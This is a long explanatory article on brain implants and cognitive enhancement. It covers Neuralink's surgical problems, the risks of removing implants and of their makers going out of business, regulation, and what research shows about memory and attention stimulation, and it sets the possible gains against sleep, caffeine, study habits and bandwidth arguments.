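For the second patient, Alex, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink reported a month later that none of his threads had pulled back. But Elon Musk estimated that only about 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, so threads that stay in place don't necessarily record anything useful.

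The public learned late that Arbaugh's threads had partially retracted. According to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*, the company seems to have published the news only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Neuralink's later claim of zero serious adverse events evidently doesn't count the retraction, since a device can lose most of its connections without injuring anyone. A buyer would want to know both the number of serious adverse events and the number of connections lost.

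### Through the dura

In May 2026 a team led by the neurosurgeon Andres Lozano in Toronto inserted Neuralink's threads through the dura without cutting it open, in an operation the company announced in June. The dura can be more than ten times as thick as a thread, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*, and it hides the blood vessels beneath. Neuralink therefore made the needles slightly thicker to keep them from bending or breaking, and developed imaging that lets the robot detect vessels through the membrane. Wexler reports in *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact* that the engineers first ran hundreds of experiments on artificial dura and imitation brains. The patient moved a cursor within an hour of the operation.

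The new method removes a delicate step that surgeons do by hand, and an intact dura should help keep brain fluid in and bacteria out. But a thicker needle displaces more tissue, and the robot has to avoid vessels that nobody can see directly. The Toronto operation shows that the threads can go through the dura and pick up usable signals. A single patient's good recovery provides almost no information about the rate of complications or whether threads that pass through the dura stay in place for years.

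### Getting it out again

In the BrainGate trial, surgeons removed the arrays from five people who had finished taking part. A thin membrane had grown over every array. One woman's array had been in place for more than five years, and removing it pulled away a piece of tissue up to 7 millimetres long, including some of the surface of her cortex. She went home the next day with no noticeable effects. In another participant, the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove all of two fine wires, and a piece may still be there.

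Healthy users would face removal or replacement more often than patients do, because they would want newer models. On Neuralink's schedule, an implant bought in 2026 would have about an eighth as many channels as one sold in 2028. If a person replaced an implant every ten years for 50 years, and each of the five operations carried a 1% risk of permanent harm, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

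This assumes that repeat operations are as safe as the first, which scar tissue makes doubtful.

The manufacturer may also disappear. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a 60-electrode retinal implant called the Argus II, and more than 350 people received its eye implants. It stopped making them in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and in 2020 it nearly ran out of money and laid off most of its staff. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described what happened to the users in a 2022 report for IEEE Spectrum. Barbara Campbell's implant had shut down for good while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and it stayed in her eye because removing it was risky. Another user needed a scan for a possible brain tumour and struggled to get advice from the company about his implant. Other users looked for second-hand parts.

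People can also be forced to give up a working implant when its maker fails. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a device that warned her of coming seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to buy the implant but eventually had to have it removed. A healthy person who lost a typing implant could go back to a keyboard, but someone who had relied on a memory implant for years might have no substitute. Tu argues that losing a function is a safety problem in such cases. A responsible seller would need to set aside money for repairs and removal before the first sale.

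### Is faster typing worth the risk?

*Postsurgical morbidity and mortality favorably informs deep brain stimulation for new indications* explains that a trial of brain surgery for a new illness weighs the hoped-for benefit against both the harm done by the illness and the harm from the operation. A healthy person has no illness to weigh and has more to lose. BrainGate participants accepted that an array in the motor cortex might worsen their paralysis. Rubin and colleagues saw no sign that it did, but they acknowledge that small losses of movement would be hard to notice in people who could barely move. In a healthy person, a small bleed in the same place could weaken a hand that already controls a mouse just as well as the implant does.

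Suppose an implant raised an average typist's speed by a fifth, from 51 words a minute to 61, for ten years. Someone who spends an hour a day pressing keys, 250 days a year, would save ten minutes a day, or 417 hours in all. For the risks, we can use the recent Spanish death rate of 0.05% and the 1% rate of permanent harm. We also assume that the person would otherwise live 40 more years, with 16 waking hours a day, and that permanent harm makes those years a fifth less valuable.

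| | Expected hours gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Faster typing | +417 |
| Death (0.05% × 233,600 hours) | −117 |
| Permanent harm (1% × 20% × 233,600 hours) | −467 |
| One week off work to recover | −40 |
| **Total** | **−207** |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone who typed for an hour and a half a day would break even, and if the rate of permanent harm fell to 0.1%, even the one-hour typist would gain more than 200 hours overall. So surgery could one day become safe enough for a modest benefit to justify it. But the table compares the implant only with a keyboard. Dictation, which needs no operation, would save the same typist about 1,700 hours over ten years at 160 words a minute, not counting time spent on corrections.

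The calculation is very different for T15, who saved some 4,600 hours. Everything he wrote in nearly two years with the implant took 580 hours and would have taken about 5,200 with the head mouse. He could also hold conversations that would otherwise hardly have been possible.

Healthy people sometimes choose risky surgery. Kidney donors accept a chance of death, now around one in 10,000 in the United States, to help someone else, and many people have cosmetic operations. An adult might reasonably accept a similar risk for a large improvement in memory or reasoning, but would first need to know the size of both the risk and the improvement.

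### What regulators would allow

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or China has approved a brain implant to improve thinking in healthy people. None has a separate regulatory route for such a product, though their rules differ in what they might allow.

American law defines medical devices broadly enough to include products meant "to affect the structure or any function of the body". An enhancement implant would therefore need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if its maker never mentioned a disease. The FDA can approve devices for healthy people, as it has with lasers for eye surgery and implants for cosmetic breast enlargement. The maker would have to show that the likely benefit outweighs the risk, but the FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces covers only paralysis and amputation. Healthy people are more likely to get implants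 through off-label use. Once the FDA approves an implant for ALS, American doctors can generally use it for other purposes, although the company can't advertise them, and hospitals and insurers may refuse.

Congress has focused on data. In September 2025, senators including Chuck Schumer proposed the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to govern data from the brain and nervous system.

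The European Union's device law covers a short list of products with no medical purpose, including cosmetic implants and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. In 2022 the European Commission put those stimulators in its highest risk class. An implant that only reads a healthy person's brain doesn't clearly belong on the list, so its maker might have to wait for the Commission to add it. Britain, which has its own system, has approved Neuralink's implant and robot only for use in research.

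China's government has been the most open about enhancement. Ethical guidelines published in February 2024 allow limited research into non-medical uses, such as improving attention and memory, if regulation is strict and the benefit is clear. They don't permit selling implants to healthy people, and the interface that China approved for commercial use is for patients.

### Surgeons and factories

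On the last day of 2025, Musk announced that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" and move to almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief (*Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push for High-Volume Brain*) that she took "high-volume" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands, and perhaps eventually tens of thousands. Neuralink had passed 30 participants by November, so it has not yet come close to hundreds a year.

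Hospitals have a similar distance to go. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that one London hospital did seven Neuralink operations between October and December 2025, or about 28 a year at that pace. Reaching 10,000 a year would take

10,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 360 hospitals

working at the same rate. Experienced teams would surely go faster, since the London operations were part of an early trial. But deep brain stimulation has had three decades to spread, and Spain, with about 47 million people, still averaged only 334 implantations a year in 2014–2019.

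Even at 10,000 implants a year, it would take 270 years to reach one per cent of American adults, or about 2.7 million people. Reaching them within ten years would take 270,000 operations a year, and if each implant lasted a decade, replacements alone would then require the same number every year, indefinitely. Robots could reduce the surgeon's part to minutes, as lasers did in eye surgery, but patients would still need scans, anaesthetic, nursing and round-the-clock access to help with problems such as infected wounds.

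Production of the implants could probably grow faster than hospitals' capacity to implant them, because they use chips and other electronic parts that industry already makes in huge numbers. The hard part is making each implant reliable enough to leave in a brain. Florian Solzbacher, co-founder of the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that making tens of thousands of devices would require thoroughly tested manufacturing processes, and recalled that the FDA once stopped a large company from selling pacemakers because of problems with their leads. A fault discovered after mass production would be much worse than a halt in sales, because the faulty implants would already be in people's heads and removing them would require the same scarce surgeons.

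## Has any brain interface improved memory or thinking?

Researchers have used electrodes in the brain to raise scores on memory tests, though almost always in patients with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control seizures, surgeons may place electrodes in the brain for a week or two to find where the seizures start, and some patients volunteer for experiments during that time. This lets researchers test stimulation without additional surgery. But doctors choose the electrode positions for other reasons, testing is limited to a few hours, and the participants' memory is often impaired.

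### Copying a pattern in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps the brain form new memories. A group led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest and Dong Song at the University of Southern California has built what it calls a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers record neurons firing in both areas while a patient does a memory test, then build a mathematical model that predicts firing in CA1 from recent firing in CA3.

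In a later session, the patient looks at a new picture while the computer reads CA3 activity. The computer calculates the CA1 firing that would go with a correct answer and delivers pulses to CA1 in that pattern for four seconds. The stimulation is meant to reinforce a pattern that the patient's brain is already producing, and the model contains no information about the picture.

A few seconds later, the patient picks the picture out from several others, which is easy. In a harder test 15 to 75 minutes afterwards, the patient has to recognise it beside two other pictures, without any stimulation. *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018) reports the first results, from eight patients. Stimulation improved their scores by 37% in a test with simple images and 35% in one with photographs.

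In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) tested 24 people from the same patient pool as the first study, so their work extends that study but doesn't independently replicate it. Each patient did some trials with a matching pattern, some with a random or mismatched one, and some with no stimulation.

| | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Wrong pattern |
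|---|---|---|---|
| 12 patients with impaired memory | 61.9% correct | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| 12 patients with normal memory | 76.1% correct | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The last column is the best evidence that the pattern matters, because the wrong pulses didn't help either group. The relative gain was 22.0% for patients with impaired memory and 9.1% for those with normal memory.

Three patients in the study are especially relevant to augmentation because they had normal memory and no history of head injury. The live model raised their scores from 68.6% to 91.8%. Three others with normal memory, who had once had serious head injuries, gained nothing, but they already scored 85.5% without stimulation and so had less room to improve. Groups of three are too small to show which result is typical.

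Roeder and colleagues also left out every trial with a picture of a building, because one type of stimulation had always lowered scores on those trials. They think the category was badly defined, since it ranged from churches to bridges. That may be true, but dropping the failures after seeing the results inflates the remaining figures.

The stimulation that failed on buildings was the group's attempt to strengthen memories of particular content. It used a fixed pattern for each of five kinds of picture: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports how well it worked for each kind of picture in 14 patients, 12 of whom were also in the 2022 study. Out of 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and worsened in five.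 With a pattern from the wrong category, it improved in seven and worsened in nine.

The wrong patterns therefore changed memory about as often as the right ones, so the results are poor evidence that the stimulation carried specific content. Each comparison relied on only six or seven stimulated trials, and the researchers estimated that they had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

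### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania focuses on timing rather than on copying a pattern. Patients study a list of 12 words, do sums for 20 seconds, then say as many of the words as they can. Over at least three sessions, software learns what each patient's brain activity looks like while they study words they will later remember. Typically, fast electrical rhythms are stronger at those moments and slow ones are weaker.

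In the next stage, the software estimates the chance that the patient will recall each word as it appears. If the estimate is below 50%, an electrode delivers half a second of current to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. The system waits for a low estimate because, according to *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, stimulation tends to help memory when the brain is storing information badly and to harm it when the brain is storing information well.

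The predictions are only slightly better than guesses. Given one word that the patient will remember and one that the patient will forget, the software ranks them correctly about 61% of the time. Even so, *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) found that the method helped in a study of 25 patients. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex made patients 15% more likely to recall a word than they were to recall similar words without stimulation. Stimulating other regions didn't improve recall.

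In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, the same group (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) studied 47 patients, 14 of whom had also taken part in the 2018 study. Because of a programming mistake, the software for 13 of the 47 had learned from scrambled data and delivered current at random moments. This accident made the study a better test by providing a comparison group. Recall fell by 3.4% in those 13 patients and rose by 10.4% in the 34 who received properly timed stimulation. The timed stimulation helped most when the electrode was close to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

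The group's latest analysis, *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026), covers 50 patients, some of whom may have been in the earlier studies. Timed stimulation raised recall by 12.4%, and random stimulation made no reliable difference. Patients who normally recalled less than about 30% of the words gained 21.5%. Those who recalled more gained 2.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

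Part of this difference could be a statistical illusion. A patient who happens to do badly on the lists without stimulation will seem to improve on the lists with stimulation, even if the current does nothing. The same illusion should appear with random stimulation, but in that case patients with poor recall gained no more than the rest. This makes it more likely that timed stimulation helps people with weak memories most.

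Percentages can make these gains sound larger than they are. In eight epilepsy patients who had also had serious head injuries, timed stimulation raised recall from 21.1% of the words to 25.2%, a relative gain of 19%. On a list of 12 words, that comes to

12 × (0.252 − 0.211) ≈ 0.5 words

or one extra word for every two lists. The patients also recalled the words less than a minute after the list ended, so the test doesn't show whether they would have remembered more the next day.

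Kahana's company, Nia Therapeutics, wants to turn the method into a treatment. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, by Kahana and Rizzuto, describes a fully implantable 64-channel prototype that they have tried in sheep. Penn Almanac reports that Kahana has a grant to study the longer-term effects of timed stimulation. That study could show whether the benefit lasts through months of use.

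### Faster decisions

Cognitive control is the ability to hold back an automatic response when the task calls for a different one. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested this ability in 14 people who already had implants, 12 for depression and two for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They saw three numbers over an upsetting or exciting picture and had to choose the one that differed from the other two. In the harder trials, the layout made them more likely to press the wrong button.

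With stimulation on, participants answered 34 milliseconds faster on average without making more mistakes. That is about 15% of the 224-millisecond delay caused by the harder layout. But stimulation sped up easy and hard trials equally, so it is less clear that it improved control in particular.

Everyone did the test first with stimulation on, then with it off. Practice can't explain the result, because it should have made the second round faster, but tiredness might. Widge and colleagues argue that neither tiredness nor haste explains it, because the same stimulation slowed people's choices between two rewards on another task minutes later and didn't change how fast they could press a button. This suggests the effect is real but depends on the task. Slower choices might be an advantage or a nuisance in daily life.

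Widge's group then tried timing the stimulation to lapses. In *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, Basu, Yousefi and colleagues studied 21 epilepsy patients, nine of whom received stimulation. Six received it on a random half of the trials. For the other three, a computer tracked response times and switched on the current when the patient slowed down. Both methods made responses faster without more errors, and the timed version had a larger effect. However, the timed version also stimulated more often, and its advantage per pulse was not statistically significant. Responses quickly slowed again once the stimulation stopped.

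In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, rats also responded faster as soon as the stimulation came on, in a task where they had to work out which of two unstated rules applied. This makes it less likely that patients' expectations caused the human results.

The benefits can be much larger for people with brain injuries. *Brain implants revive cognitive abilities long after traumatic brain injury* (Bai and Erickson, 2023) describes Gina Arata, who could no longer focus well enough to read after a car accident in 2001. A deep brain implant improved her focus, memory and mood. Five people in her trial became 32% faster on average at a test of joining numbers and letters in order. But the trial had no separate control group, and only one participant had the stimulation secretly switched off for comparison.

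### Fewer words a minute

Deep brain stimulation can also make some kinds of thinking worse. The clearest evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. In a verbal fluency test, people have a minute or so to say as many words as they can that start with a given letter or belong to a category such as animals, and they normally score one point per word. *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment* pooled six studies with about 800 patients. Those with implants scored about three points lower on the letter test and two points lower on the category test than patients who received only medical treatment.

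Other reviews give the loss in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* finds a drop of about half a standard deviation on the category test with electrodes at either of the usual sites. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* finds a drop of 0.84 on the letter test and 0.31 in learning and memory, but no clear change in other abilities.

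Nobody knows why this happens. *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* lists the current itself, small injuries from inserting the electrodes, the position of the electrodes and changes in medication as possible causes. If inserting the electrodes is to blame, switching off the current would not restore fluency. Someone with Parkinson's may accept losing a few words a minute in exchange for steadier movement, but the same side effect could cancel out whatever a healthy person gained from a memory implant.

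### Healthy people and stimulation through the skull

Most experiments on healthy people use stimulation from outside the head. The cheapest method is to pass a weak direct current through the scalp. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any of the cognitive measures they examined. Critics objected that the analysis split the data into groups too small to reveal modest effects. In 2016 a larger review by Josefien Dedoncker and colleagues found that healthy people answered slightly faster, but not more accurately, with stimulation of the front of the brain. In 2019 Giulia Galli and colleagues found no reliable gain in long-term memory.

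Alternating current, which is meant to strengthen the brain's own rhythms, has a better record. In 2023, Shrey Grover and colleagues combined about 100 studies of it, with nearly 2,900 participants, and found small to moderate improvements in several abilities, including memory and attention. This is the most encouraging review of the methods that need no surgery. However, it mixes healthy people with patients, and the studies are mostly small and use different frequencies and tasks, so it is a poor guide to what a healthy person could expect from any one device.

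The effect of magnetic stimulation depends on its timing. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lysianne Beynel and colleagues found that pulses delivered during a task usually make people worse at it, which is why researchers use them to find out what a brain area does. Pulses delivered beforehand sometimes help. An earlier meta-analysis by Andre Brunoni and Marie-Anne Vanderhasselt found that magnetic stimulation made people faster and more accurate on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. That analysis included patients as well as healthy people. Repeating the sessions doesn't guarantee a gain. In *Theta burst stimulation on the fronto-cerebellar connective network promotes cognitive processing speed*, five sessions produced no statistically significant change in reaction times.

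Focused ultrasound is newer, and there is much less evidence on whether it improves thinking. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it at the touch area of healthy people's brains and found that the participants got better at telling whether one or two points were touching a finger. Most later human studies have also measured perception, movement or brain activity rather than memory or reasoning.

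Timing the stimulation may also help with attention. *Closed-Loop Transcranial Electrical Neurostimulation for Sustained Attention Enhancement* describes a pilot study in which healthy students received current adjusted to their brain activity. Their reaction times fell, but their accuracy improved less consistently.

A brain interface can help train attention without stimulating the brain. In 2015 researchers had people do a dull task in a scanner while software searched the scans for signs that their attention was slipping. Whenever it found them, the task became harder as a cue to concentrate. After one session, participants did better than people who received feedback based on someone else's brain activity. The experiment didn't establish how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other work.

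### From one brain to another

Some researchers have connected brains directly, in the hope that people might one day think together. The best-known example is BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington described in 2019. Three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate the falling block. They answered by looking at one of two flickering lights, and an EEG cap detected the choice. The third person couldn't see where the block had to land. This person received the answers through magnetic pulses to the visual cortex, which produced a flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't rotate".

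Five groups made the right move 81.25% of the time. By Wolpaw's formula, a yes-or-no choice at that accuracy conveys

1 + 0.8125 log₂ 0.8125 + 0.1875 log₂ 0.1875 ≈ 0.30 bits

per block. Even at one block every ten seconds, that would be 0.03 bits per second, about 400 times slower than speech. The participants also didn't share a thought in any ordinary sense, because the third person had to learn beforehand what a flash meant.

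In an earlier experiment, in 2014, Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. They turned each letter into five binary digits. The sender selected each digit by imagining a movement, and the receiver perceived it as a flash or no flash. Each word contained 20 bits, but the team sent it seven times to guard against errors, so at about two bits a minute, one word took around 70 minutes.

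In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Hampson's group recorded hippocampal patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate the hippocampus of other rats. The recipients did better on a memory task with delays they had not experienced before. This suggests that some patterns work in more than one brain, at least for a task with only a few possible choices.

### Compared with sleep, coffee and practice

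The memory implants have the strongest claim to improving cognition. The 19% gain in patients with head injuries corresponds to about 0.44 standard deviations by the researchers' estimate, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 67th percentile. In 2021 Chloe Newbury and colleagues pooled experiments on sleep and found that missing a night's sleep before learning lowers memory by about 0.62 standard deviations. A good night's sleep therefore helps the memory of a healthy but tired person at least as much as timed stimulation helped these patients.

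Coffee is a better comparison for the faster decisions. Moderate doses of caffeine reliably shorten reaction times and help people stay alert, especially when they are tired, but do much less for memory. The published studies used different tasks, so their results can't be fairly compared with Widge's 34-millisecond improvement, but caffeine can make responses slightly quicker for a few hours without surgery.

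Better study habits can match the largest gains from the hippocampal prosthesis. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they remembered. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled 56% of the ideas, and those who had reread it recalled 42%. That is a relative gain of a third, close to the 35% from the first prosthesis study, and it lasted a week instead of 75 minutes.

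Training can improve memory far more. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues taught people to remember words by imagining them at places along a familiar route. After six weeks of half-hour daily sessions, they recalled about 62 words from a list of 72, up from 26, and they kept much of the gain four months later. But such training helps only with material that suits the technique. In a 1980 study, a student who practised for more than 200 hours raised the number of digits he could repeat from seven to about 80, but he could still repeat only about six letters.

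It is also unclear whether gains from implants carry over to other tasks, because researchers have tested them on word lists, pictures and button presses. Nobody has shown that stimulation helps a person learn a language, follow a difficult argument or do better at work. An implant might have broader benefits than a memory trick, because it acts on how the brain stores many kinds of information. That would be an advantage over practice, but researchers need to test it on several kinds of material over weeks or months.

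How much a healthy person could gain is also uncertain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the patients with better recall gained 2.8%, with a standard error of 3.3. For a group of 18, the 95% confidence interval is

2.8 ± 2.11 × 3.3, or roughly −4% to +10%

so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The electrodes were also where doctors needed them to find seizures, and better placement might produce larger gains. On the other hand, someone whose memory already works well has fewer lapses for timed stimulation to correct.

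Researchers could study augmentation without operating on healthy people. Thousands of patients already have implants for epilepsy or movement disorders, and some of them have excellent memories. If a suitable device raised these patients' memory scores above their previous best, and the gain lasted for months and extended to things they wanted to learn, it would be the first good evidence of augmentation by an implant.

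## What kind of link would make a person think better?

Stimulation that improves patients' memory takes only a few electrodes, because it helps the brain store what the person is already studying. Advocates of high-bandwidth links are more ambitious and want a person and a computer to exchange so much information that the person thinks better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known reasons to doubt that this would work in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

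### Would more data help?

Bostrom considers implants that would give people perfect recall and fast arithmetic. He doesn't call such links impossible, but he thinks healthy people are unlikely to use them widely "any time soon", because surgery is risky and people can get most of the benefits from computers outside the body. He writes that "we do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet.

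Bostrom also doubts that the brain could use the extra data. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the visual cortex, which is very good at extracting meaning from them. Sending in more would do little to speed up thought unless the brain also got better at making sense of the data. Almost the whole brain is involved in that task, so the person would need a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considers another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one could run it outside the body and avoid the surgery.

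AI assistants have strengthened the point about outside devices since 2014. The argument that more data would require better machinery across almost the whole brain is weaker, because it applies to implants that send data into the brain but not to those that change how the brain works. Timed stimulation, for example, has improved recall in some patients without anything like an artificial brain.

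A computer could also process the data first, for example by searching a thousand papers and passing on one sentence, but a person can read that sentence on a screen. An implant that sends data into the brain would therefore be useful only for information that is too rich for the senses but still simple enough for the brain to use.

A researcher interviewed in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* also says that people can see text faster than they can understand it, and that their muscles could type faster than they can make meaningful decisions. The researcher would use brain links only for things the body can't do, such as controlling a powerful robot.

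### Who approves the message?

Jiang expects the gains from reading the brain to flatten as well, because people can confirm their choices only so fast. An implant with more electrodes would pick up words that a person considered and rejected, movements they prepared and cancelled, and feelings they would rather keep private. The person would have to recognise each of these and agree to send it before it became a message.

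Prediction can still save time by reducing the number of choices. Suppose a perfect decoder wrote out each sentence as soon as the person had the idea, so that the person only had to read and approve it. At the average reading speed, that gives about 20 bits per second, compared with 13 for speech, and is nearly five times the output of an average typist. An AI assistant that drafts an email already offers much of this gain, since the user reads the draft and presses a key. The implant would add a better guess at what the person meant. People don't proofread their sentences before they speak, so someone who trusted a decoder as much as their own speech could also skip the reading. The limit would then be how fast they could form ideas.

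Some useful signals don't need approval at all. Imagine a device that could tell, with 80% accuracy, whether the user had just noticed a mistake by an AI assistant. If mistakes occurred half the time, each reading would convey

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

That is very little, but it would take the user no effort and could arrive while their hands and voice were busy.

### A bonobo with a perfect implant

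In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), the neurologist Mijail Serruya (writing as mdserruya) compares humans with bonobos. Both species have similar eyes, ears and hands, so they take in and give out information at similar rates. They differ in the brain's internal architecture, such as humans' larger prefrontal cortex and circuits for language. Serruya argues that even a perfect Neuralink would therefore not give a bonobo a human's cognitive abilities.

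Evidence for this comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers and learned to communicate with a keyboard of several hundred symbols. In tests by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, he correctly carried out about 70% of 660 spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old child did. The keyboard let him express far more than he could with his voice, but his messages rarely contained more than a few symbols.

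The comparison is good evidence that extra channels can't make up for missing circuits, but weaker evidence about humans, who have the circuits and might use them better with a new source of information. Serruya's explanation also allows that some implants could help, because richer connections inside the brain are part of what distinguishes humans, and an implant might add more.

### A mathematician looks for a lemma

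An example shows how much time a perfect link could save. A mathematician partway through a proof needs a lemma, a smaller result that she has half forgotten. She asks, "When can I swap a limit and an integral for unbounded functions?" Her question is 12 words long, and the lemma is 40.

The table uses the average speeds for typing (51 words a minute), speaking and listening (160) and reading (238). The other times are assumptions: five seconds for her to form the question, two for the computer to find the lemma, and a minute for her to check that it fits the proof. The ideal implant sends the question as soon as she forms it and delivers the lemma instantly.

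| Step | Keyboard and screen | Voice assistant | Ideal implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the question | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Send the question | 14 s | 4.5 s | 0 s |
| Find the lemma | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Take in the lemma | 10 s | 15 s | 0 s |
| Check that it fits | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| **Total** | **91 s** | **86.5 s** | **67 s** |

The quickest ordinary method is to ask aloud and read the answer, which takes 81.5 seconds. The ideal implant would save 14.5 seconds, or 18%, mostly by letting her take in the lemma instantly. That is the less realistic part, since no one knows how to write a sentence into a brain. An implant that only read her question would save 4.5 seconds, or about 6%. If the check took ten minutes instead of one, even the ideal implant would save only 2%.

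Short questions benefit more. If she wants to know 17 cubed, she might need a second to form the question, three-quarters of a second to say it and half a second to read "4,913". The ideal implant would cut the total from 2.25 seconds to one.

Small delays can also change how people work. In a 2004 experiment, Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. When participants had to move the mouse and click to see the programme details, they relied more on imperfect memory than when they could glance at them. A mathematician who could check a hunch without effort might therefore check many more hunches. This effect on behaviour, which the table leaves out, is probably the best argument for reducing delay. But a good screen can reduce delay too. One advocate of links imagined a chess player who thinks of a move and gets a computer's evaluation within milliseconds. A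 chess program can evaluate every legal move and colour the good ones on an on-screen board before the player has thought of any.

The hardest step for a mathematician may be noticing that a lemma would help. An AI assistant that follows her draft could suggest one unprompted, but it would know only what she had written or said. An implant might detect that she was stuck, or which part of the problem she was thinking about, before she could put it into words. That would give the assistant information it couldn't get from a keyboard, but nobody has decoded anything so specific about abstract thought.

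### Information that doesn't fit the senses

In *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an independent writer on ways to raise human intelligence, looks for inputs that an implant could deliver better than a screen. He dismisses most of the popular ideas. A built-in compass or infrared vision would be fun, but goggles could provide them without surgery.

His better candidates have too many dimensions for the senses. Human colour vision gives roughly three values for each point in a scene, because the eye has three types of cone, while an implant might supply ten values. An implant might also carry several conversations on separate channels, whereas the ear receives them mixed together. Or it might deliver the internal activity of an AI system, which consists of thousands of numbers with no natural layout in space.

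A screen could display thousands of numbers as small flickering squares, but they would look like static. To use one square, the person would have to find it and look at it, and its signal would reach different neurons whenever the eyes moved. An implanted channel would always reach the same neurons, which might make its meaning easier to learn. The argument is reasonable, though Benson-Tilsen offers it as speculation.

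He also suggests saving a thought by recording neurons in many places and later replaying the pattern through electrodes. That would be useful for a half-formed idea that the person can't yet write down. But he thinks it could fail, for example if the recorded neurons are too few to capture the thought or if their meaning changes before the replay.

### How quickly can a brain learn a new channel?

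All these ideas depend on learning. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (2013) cited many experiments in which animals had learned arbitrary links between their neurons and a device, but left open whether the brain's wiring limits such learning. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) found such a limit in *Neural constraints on learning*.

Researchers trained two monkeys to move a cursor to one of eight targets using activity recorded on 85 to 91 channels in the motor cortex. The activity of connected neurons tends to rise and fall together, and about ten shared patterns captured most of the joint activity. If every channel could vary independently, the activity could change in about 90 separate ways. The researchers called the set of combinations of the shared patterns the "intrinsic manifold".

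Their decoder worked in two steps. It first converted the firing rates, *u*, into the strengths of the ten patterns, *z*, and then converted those strengths into a cursor velocity, *v*:

*z* = *Au*, and *v* = *Bz*

where *A* and *B* are tables of weights. Once a monkey could use the cursor well, the researchers changed one of the steps. Changing *B* gave the familiar patterns new effects, so that a pattern that used to move the cursor up might now move it left. Changing *A* meant that the monkey could succeed only by producing combinations of firing that its neurons didn't normally produce.

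The monkeys regained good control with the familiar patterns within a session of a few hundred attempts, but hardly improved with the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had chosen decoder changes of both kinds that were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes from individual neurons. After learning new effects for familiar patterns, the monkeys were briefly clumsy when the original decoder was restored, as people are with an old tool after adapting to a new one. They showed no such clumsiness after the other kind of change, which suggests that they had learned little from it. In an account by NICHD, a US health research institute, Sadtler compares the task to using a computer mouse that someone has turned upside down.

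The order of neural activity is also hard to change. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity* describes a later experiment in which the same group rewarded monkeys for running a natural sequence of motor activity backwards. The monkeys could see on a screen what they had to do, but couldn't do it within one to two hours.

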